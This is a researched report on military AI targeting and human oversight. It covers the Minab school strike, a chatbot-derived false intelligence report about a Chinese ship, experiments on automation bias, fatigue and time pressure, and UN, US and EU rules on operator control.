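Published death tolls differ, partly because nearly all come from Iranian officials and an internet blackout made them hard to check. Amnesty International (2026) recorded the early official figures. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, although the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120. Four days later the authorities published photographs of 119 children. American news organisations, including Michigan Public (2026), reported at least 165 deaths that month.

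Later counts are somewhat lower and more detailed. The journalist Zev Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, including 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157. Fifteen of the children were six years old.

| Origin of the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | 119 pictured | Amnesty International |
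| American news reports, March | At least 165 | "Many" | Michigan Public |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |

The third row differs from the others. Other sources give 168 as the total killed, so somebody may have mistaken it for the number of children and then added 14 adults. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives a similar total of about 180. The two most detailed counts agree to within one on total deaths and three on children killed.

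### The unpublished Pentagon inquiry

The American military knew almost immediately that something had hit the site of the school, an official told Associated Press (2026). President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, news organisations were reporting that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. Investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike.

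A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept it. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" and acknowledged that it had linked the strike to an American missile. In July Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

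Cohen reports that, as of early July, the military had also not ordered the third phase of its standard damage assessment. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two phases, which assess whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

American officials disagree about the reason. One told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the delay since April was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead at once, and one described the Pentagon as "in damage control". A year earlier, the same kind of assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated"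 Iran's nuclear programme, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

The secrecy affects targeting. According to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from the interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Some two dozen Democratic senators asked Cooper and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what the department was doing to prevent a recurrence. With the report withheld, the public has no official account of what Central Command changed, if anything. The Pentagon announced a programme for AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, and some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have caught the school, if commanders did not bypass its warnings too.

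### What the UN mission found

In September 2026 the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the findings are not legally binding.

The mission's experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They rejected the explanations that the missile had gone astray or that an attack on the compound next door had damaged the school, and they found no evidence of military use of the school. They also concluded that American forces had gone beyond negligence by acting recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian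 object, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports.

If CNN's account is correct, it would support the finding of recklessness, because commanders who ignored a warning cannot easily claim that they were unaware of the risk. But they could have known that many files were old without knowing that one particular building might be a school. How substantial the risk looked at the time depends on how many files carried warnings and how often old entries had turned out to be wrong.

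The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from most accounts of the database error. If so, the planners had a recent report about a person as well as an old label for a building, and they had even more reason to look at a new picture. It would also mean that linking the databases might not have been enough, since a report of an important target can lead people to overlook doubts about a place.

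The White House and the State Department dismissed the findings, and the White House spokesperson said that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. As reported, neither response addressed how the school came to be on the list.

### Human error, neglect or speed

Most of the disagreement about Minab concerns how far back to look for the cause. The narrowest explanation is that people made a mistake with old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human error, based on what its sources said, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. The wrong label existed years before the war, so staff using paper maps and the same database could have made the same mistake.

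Others put more weight on long neglect of the people and systems that keep target data accurate. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. According to the Associated Press, more than 45 senators complained that the Pentagon had hollowed out an office Congress had set up to reduce civilian casualties.

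Critics of the campaign's speed see a danger in how commanders use AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. He called the time operators have to review them "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He thought AI that merely copied existing military tasks could make such errors happen faster. He was less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides than with whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

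These explanations are compatible, and asking what would have prevented the strike helps to weigh them. The building would still have been labelled a naval facility without Maven. If the analyst's note had been in the database, a reviewer would probably have taken the building off the target list. If commanders had obeyed the warnings, somebody would have had to look at the site again. The evidence is strongest for the bad data and the decision to disregard the warnings, and neglect explains why the data was so bad.

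The more indirect case against AI is that Maven, though it did not pick out the school, helped create the demand for targets that left no time to check it. A system that can plan 1,000 strikes in a day makes it possible for commanders to seek 1,000 targets for the first day, and CNN's sources said the warnings were ignored because of the rush to supply them. The slower work of finding out what each old building had become did not speed up to match. This argument is plausible, though commanders have rushed target lists in wars without any AI, and only the inquiry's records could show what these commanders would have done with slower tools.

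### Whether staff were tired or overloaded

No public evidence shows that a tired person approved the strike on the school. The published accounts do not establish how long the analysts and commanders had worked, how they had slept, or how many targets each handled. The strike came in the opening hour of the assault, so exhaustion from a long campaign cannot explain it. Staff may have worked long hours during the preparations, but this is speculation.

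Overload is somewhat more likely. Shanahan's difficulty in filling targeting posts suggests that too few people were maintaining a large database, and an overstretched analyst might well review a building without updating its entry. But his example is from nine years before the strike, and nobody has connected it to the people who reviewed this site. Feldstein's remark about short review times is a general judgement about AI targeting, not an observation of the staff who prepared the list for Iran.

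Haste is the pressure described in testimony, and CNN's account attributes its effect to a choice by senior commanders. The investigators' interviews and the system's logs could show whether any reviewers stopped to verify old files. If only some did, their workload and hours might explain the difference. An instruction or an unspoken understanding would be the more likely cause if none did.

### The Chinese ship

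A second error during the war was closer to the popular idea of an AI mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.

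The report was false. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) says that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

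The analyst seems to have made an error of commission by accepting a wrong answer from the software, although it is hard to be sure without knowing what the chatbot was asked and what it replied. Nothing published shows that the analyst was tired or short of time. The next stage matters at least as much for human control, because the answer was by then in an intelligence report that looked to the people planning the operation like an ordinary document written by a colleague. They could have refused to act on it, but to judge it properly they would have needed to know that part of the reasoning came from a chatbot. Senior Israeli commanders had a similar problem when their reports did not distinguish software's findings from people's.

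The ship and school cases also show how much depends on someone checking again before an attack. Officials found the error about the ship's cargo in time, but the Minab strike went ahead even though the corrective information had existed for seven years.

### Early use in Somalia

Maven had influenced strikes before the Iran war. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an incident during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most American surveillance was focused on his compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The other two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

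The software worked as its designers intended, finding a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. But detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is in it. Because of the detection, the commander had a new decision to make during a dangerous raid, using whatever else was known about the vehicle. How much else was known and how long the commander had to decide are not public.

Maven had reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, earlier than outsiders had realised. In Somalia, American special forces used it at Baledogle airbase, with models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

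*Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars in November 2026, examined civilian harm around the time the software arrived. It found that harm increased with the introduction of AI and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the promise that better detection alone would spare civilians.

The rise in recorded civilian deaths between the periods is weak evidence that Maven caused it. The number of strikes in which the algorithms played a part remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. More strikes, looser rules on whom to attack or better recording of deaths could each have raised the count, even without Maven. Death totals also cannot show what an operator at Baledogle saw on the screen, or how long that person looked before passing a target on.

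## Experiments on following wrong advice

Researchers plant errors in a machine's advice to measure how often people follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) and, less reliably, how often they reject it when it is correct (algorithm aversion). Wartime records don't include these rates. In a few experiments, researchers also keep people awake all night or hurry them to test whether strain makes them more likely to follow the machine.

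### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take part in an experiment, which 236 completed for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds per image, with part of the aircraft hidden. The last five rounds were harder, and one of the three features could be hidden entirely.

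After answering, a cadet usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described its source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through both.

The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had already done the same task. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

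The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for civilians (143 of 1,592). The researchers found algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials for both groups.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to how often civilians changed theirs. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong however the source was described.

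### Two rates from the same trials

Kahn and colleagues also give a second pair of rates for following wrong advice, about twice as high as the first.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of those trials in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

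The first pair of rates includes trials in which the advice was right, so it understates how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. If 50 trials in 100 carry wrong advice and a participant follows it four times, the rate is 4 percent of all trials but 8 percent of the trials with wrong advice. The second pair counts only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, which makes it the better guide to how often people follow a wrong recommendation. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

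Even the second pair of figures probably understates the problem. The trial totals match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which participants had already chosen the wrong answer the AI recommended and could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, cadets abandoned roughly 11 percent of their right answers after wrong advice, and civilians roughly 35 percent.

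The same flaw affects the aversion figure more seriously. A cadet who was right at first, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The equal rates are therefore poor evidence that the two groups were equally reluctant to take good advice, and can't be used to calculate d′.

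Other limits affect how far the results apply to a targeting cell:

- The civilian data date from 2022, three years before the cadets took part and before many people had used a chatbot.
- Participants always received a recommendation when they could change an answer, so the experiment could not test errors of omission.
- Fatigue did not vary, and the time limit changed together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of three fewer seconds is unknown.

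The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but they did not test this. Cadets also differ from civilians because the academy selects its students, and 59 percent of the cadets had a science or engineering education, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. Advice that is wrong half the time also soon gives people reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Officers using software that is right 99 times in 100 may therefore be easier to mislead than these cadets were.

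### The nine-country study

The civilians came from a sample of about 9,000 adults whom Horowitz and Kahn surveyed for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

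Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest score, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people trust it more than none at all. The estimates for high scores are less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 got both knowledge questions completely right.

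Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 points when it came from a human analyst. They seem to have relied more on any available help when they could see less. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming machines for everything people do with their advice under pressure.

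### Professionals and realistic tasks

Most of these participants were new to aircraft identification, and nothing depended on their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that both conditions increase automation bias. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them for judgments they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that suited them.

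Experts can be badly misled too. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions hurt very experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

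The losses were far smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. These participants gave a diagnosis before seeing any feedback, which may have protected them, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

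### A night without sleep

Safety experts often expect tired people to rely more on machines. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that users are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are handling several tasks and nearing the end of a shift. However, two experiments that kept people awake all night did not find that sleep loss made them follow more wrong advice.

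In Berlin, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with help from software that diagnosed its faults. Each student worked one session starting at 10 a.m. and another starting at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The software was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students worked this second session by day and half by night.

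Seven of the 16 students who met the error by day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The sleepy students also checked more thoroughly, looking at 97 percent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent by day. They took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 by day. They seem to have known that they were impaired and made up for it. The extra care took effort, and they reacted more slowly on a side task.

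One error per student is little evidence, and the students had advantages that operators may lack. The experimenters had warned them that the software could be wrong, and the students could call up every reading they needed with one click. Still, the result shows that sleepy people do not necessarily accept recommendations automatically when they can check them and have a reason to do so.

The other experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), tested active-duty American personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The researchers analysed 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours and did sessions at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am the next day. Participants worked without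 the software in one of the two daytime sessions.

Because the researchers knew which circles were wrong, their averages allow a rough estimate of d′.

| Session with software | Accepted wrong cues | Rejected right cues | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 26.8% | 21.7% | 1.4 |
| Half past midnight | 21.2% | 17.4% | 1.7 |
| Seven the next morning | 23.1% | 19.4% | 1.6 |

The changes are too small and uncertain to show that the operators improved. But after a night awake, they still rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong cues and fewer than one-fifth of the right ones, so they were clearly not approving cues automatically. Practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue, because the sleepless sessions always came last. The operators also worked faster, averaging 73 minutes in the final session compared with 103 in the daytime one.

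They did become worse at judging when they were right. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and the average rating for false detections rose from 2.1 in the daytime to 2.5 on the second morning. The chance that a correct detection would get a higher rating than a false one fell from about 75 to 70 percent. In real missions, the Navy uses these ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. A tired operator could therefore mislead commanders by being too confident in false detections, even without accepting more of the software's errors.

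Both experiments covered a single night, and participants could largely set their own pace within a session. The results do not rule out harm from weeks of short sleep, like that of the Predator crews at Nellis, or from exhaustion combined with a deadline.

Supervising a machine can also make people sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people on their usual sleep schedules when driving a car and when supervising one that drove itself. While supervising, they felt sleepier, drifted into sleep more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention. The students in Berlin had faults to diagnose and several side tasks to keep them busy, and an operator who only has to watch may find it much harder to compensate.

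### Less time to look

Time pressure has a clearer effect on reliance, though not necessarily on how often people accept errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

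The system's help improved accuracy at all three speeds, and most when participants had the least time. Relying on it more when hurried was sensible, because it was more accurate than they were and haste made them less accurate. The system's errors lowered their accuracy at every speed, but they did not accept significantly more of those errors when hurried. The experiment could easily have missed such an effect, because each person saw only two errors at each speed. On average, participants with the system's help were still less accurate than the system would have been alone, so they overruled it too often when it was right or too rarely when it was wrong.

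Other results conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which people examined X-rays less when they were hurried and had an automated aid. This is more worrying than saving time by following a good system's verdict, because it leaves people less able to notice when the system is wrong. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sought and followed automated help more on difficult tasks, even though unreliable help could worsen their performance.

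Participants in these experiments had time to read the advice and answer, and none of them supervised several vehicles or faced an incoming missile. The results therefore can't establish how a Patriot crew would behave with one minute left, or how well one soldier could check the choices of a dozen robots.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

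*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how wrong AI advice affects human judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave a sound assessment in the first two cases and the opposite of what the evidence suggested in the third. Half the participants saw each assessment before making their own judgment and half saw it afterwards. In both experiments, the wrong assessment lowered accuracy, particularly among people who saw it before judging.

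Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people chose which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. Those who chose before seeing a wrong suggestion were more accurate and less likely to follow it, though some still did. In the other, people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they estimated once before seeing the algorithm's estimate and again afterward.

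In official practice, a program's advice often comes before the human's judgment. A program called RisCanvi, for example, rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. Officials change it only 3.2 percent of the time, which is hard to defend when fewer than one in five of the prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend.

Making an independent judgment before seeing the advice took the face-matching participants a few seconds, but a targeting analyst might have to study every file as though the software did not exist, which would lose much of the time the software was meant to save. Staff could limit the extra work by judging first only in a random sample of cases or for strikes that put many civilians at risk.

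The West Point, nine-country and face-matching experiments all had participants answer before they saw any advice. Answering first may have lowered their error rates, and the same people might well have followed wrong advice more often in a targeting system that displayed its recommendation first.

### Required checks and pauses

The Berlin students who caught the software's daytime error had looked at every reading needed to test the diagnosis. Those who missed it had looked at 61.5 percent of them on average. Requiring a check therefore looks promising, especially since thorough checking took the students only seconds. But the students checked voluntarily, and those who looked at everything may have been more careful people. Requiring a careless reviewer to open every file can't ensure that the reviewer reads it.

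A forced pause has the same weakness. Disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds would add half an hour to a day of 60 reviews, and an officer could spend the time looking elsewhere. A pause is more likely to help if the officer must use it to answer a question about the evidence, such as how old the latest photograph of the building is, though these experiments did not test this.

Designers can also reduce the effort of refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, the interface encourages approval regardless of the evidence. Designers could easily equalise the effort, for example by requiring a short reason for either decision.

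Checking every AI output may be impractical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weak points and concentrate on borderline cases. That saves time, but in targeting it would miss errors made with high confidence, such as those caused by an outdated database entry.

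### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether showing the reasons for a recommendation helps. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much. But they reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch.

An explanation such as "changes phones often and belongs to a suspicious group" adds to a targeting officer's reading but contains almost nothing the officer can check. It may raise the officer's confidence simply because it seems to give a reason. By contrast, if the system shows a dated photograph with a circle around a supposed launcher, the officer can look at the circle and see whether a launcher is there. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or very hard to follow can increase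 misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

An explanation also takes time to read. If an officer has 20 seconds, a paragraph of reasons may use up the time needed to look at the target.

### Automation that adjusts to workload

Another proposal is to let software take over more of the work when an operator is overloaded or tired. The Berlin experiment indicates the possible benefits and drawbacks of such a system, although it did not adjust automation to each student's condition. Half of the students had software that only diagnosed faults, while the other half had software that also carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis.

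Students using the more automated version dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day, while those using the simpler version were slower at first during the night. But when the experimenters took the software away for the last 40 minutes, the students who had been using the more automated version had much more trouble working by hand at night than by day.

This matters for weapons because software may fail at the busiest moment, through jamming, lost communications or an attack unlike any in its training data. If a system took over during a surge and then failed, a tired operator with little recent practice would have to take back the work. Regular periods of manual work could reduce this danger, though the work would be slower during those periods.

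### Planted test cases

Airport security software can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then reveal that it was a test. The tests are meant partly to measure screeners' performance and partly to keep them looking by making targets less rare. Smith and colleagues note that people searching for rare targets tend to stop too soon.

An army could do the same by slipping known errors into the recommendations that officers review. If one item in 20 were a test, officers would have about 5 percent more to review. Ten tests would usually be enough to distinguish someone who catches 80 percent of errors from someone who catches 25 percent. If passing required six catches out of ten, only about 3 percent of the better reviewers would fail by chance, and about 2 percent of the worse ones would pass.

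At one test per 20 items, an officer would have to review 200 items to complete ten tests, so the results would come too late to show that the officer was tiring on a particular night. Pooling many officers' results by hour of the shift would show much sooner whether detection falls towards morning. Commanders could then compare rested and tired staff on real work, which no published account of a wartime targeting system allows.

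The errors in the tests would need to resemble the ones that matter. Officers who catch an obviously misplaced school may still miss that a militant's phone is in his brother's pocket. They may also learn to recognise artificial cases. An army would have to ensure that a wrongly approved test target could never reach an aircraft.

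## Rules for operators and the dispute over where control should sit

The UN's draft rules on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's directive on them, the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI and the EU's AI Act set no limit on how long people who review targets may work. By comparison, an airline pilot in the United States who reports for duty at one in the morning may normally work for at most nine hours. The four texts deal to varying degrees with training, screens and automation bias, but hardly at all with workload, decision time, rest or staffing. One reason may be that governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much control over a weapon its operator should have.

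### The UN draft after the 2026 sessions

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of governmental experts (GGE) three years, 2024 to 2026, to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should train operators, give them understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, and limit where, for how long and how many times it may attack by itself.

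The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, but only after a few delegations had obtained large cuts. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), compares the report with the chair's June draft. The cuts removed the cap on the number of autonomous engagements, a rule that a weapon's targets or mission limits could not change substantially without a person's approval, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the report no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

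Human Rights Watch does not list training, interfaces or automation bias among the losses. But the missing cap on engagements also affects operators, because it would have restricted how many attacks could follow from one person's decision. That was the closest the draft came to limiting workload.

Delegates also argued over word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", while the final report requires "control and human judgement". In 2025, Pakistan had described judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. It described control as the ability to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Supporters of the original order feared that "control" without "human" before it could be left to a machine. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred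 the old wording but accepted the new because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control.

Pakistan's distinction is useful because an operator can have either ability without the other. In Kandahar in 2010, the relief captain and the unit's lawyer correctly judged that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike, but they had no quick way to stop one. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could stop a strike by withholding his approval, but he had no evidence on which to judge it.

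The Review Conference that November had to decide what to do with the report. Most governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties had backed negotiations, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots later counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

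Magnus Løvold, a disarmament specialist who followed the last night of bargaining, recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

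The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. As a result, no new international rule on operators' working conditions is likely before 2029, and even the wording on control can be read narrowly. Another UN transcript records Turkey's statement, before the report was adopted, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia likewise told delegates that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

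### What four texts require

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must show the system's status and be readily understandable to trained operators. The United States launched the Political Declaration the same year, and dozens of states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, such as software used in hiring or policing, and Article 26 requires organisations that use it to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act.

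| | UN draft, December 2025 | US directive, 2023 | Political Declaration, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Interface | Should be understandable | Must be understandable to trained operators | Not mentioned | Must allow effective oversight |
| Automation bias | States should reduce it | Not named | Training should reduce it | Design must let overseers stay aware of it |
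| Workload | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time to decide | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rest | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Staffing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two people must confirm some biometric matches |

Operators have some protection despite the empty rows. Armed forces have their own rest rules for aircrew, and a commander who exhausts the staff may breach a general duty to take precautions. But a general duty sets no numerical limit that an analyst could cite when a superior orders another double shift.

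The texts also leave out many of these operators. The UN draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September the chair explained that this depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its main purpose, so the draft could cover an air defence system with an automatic mode even while its crew approves every shot. It does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender and Maven. The American directive also applies to weapon systems, not free-standing intelligence software.

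The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it is relevant here only as a model, and not yet a mature one. Its duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing. Of the four texts, only the Political Declaration expressly includes military decision-support systems, and it is not legally binding. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI beyond autonomous weapons since 2023.

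The AI Act's treatment of automation bias also shows the limits of a rule about the operator's state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the uneven division of responsibility between a system's providers and the organisations that use it. Providers have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but they don't set the shifts or the daily quota. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a court would have to establish what the overseer was conscious of while clicking, which is much harder to prove than how much time the overseer had.

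### Flight-duty limits and a version for targeting staff

American rules for passenger airlines, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, regulate the conditions of work instead of asking whether a pilot feels alert. That makes sense, since Van Dongen's volunteers stopped noticing their own decline after a few days of short sleep. For an ordinary two-pilot crew used to the local time zone, the main limits are these:

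| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duty starting between 07:00 and noon, one or two flights | 14 hours |
| The same start, seven or more flights | 11.5 hours |
| Duty starting between midnight and 04:00 | 9 hours |
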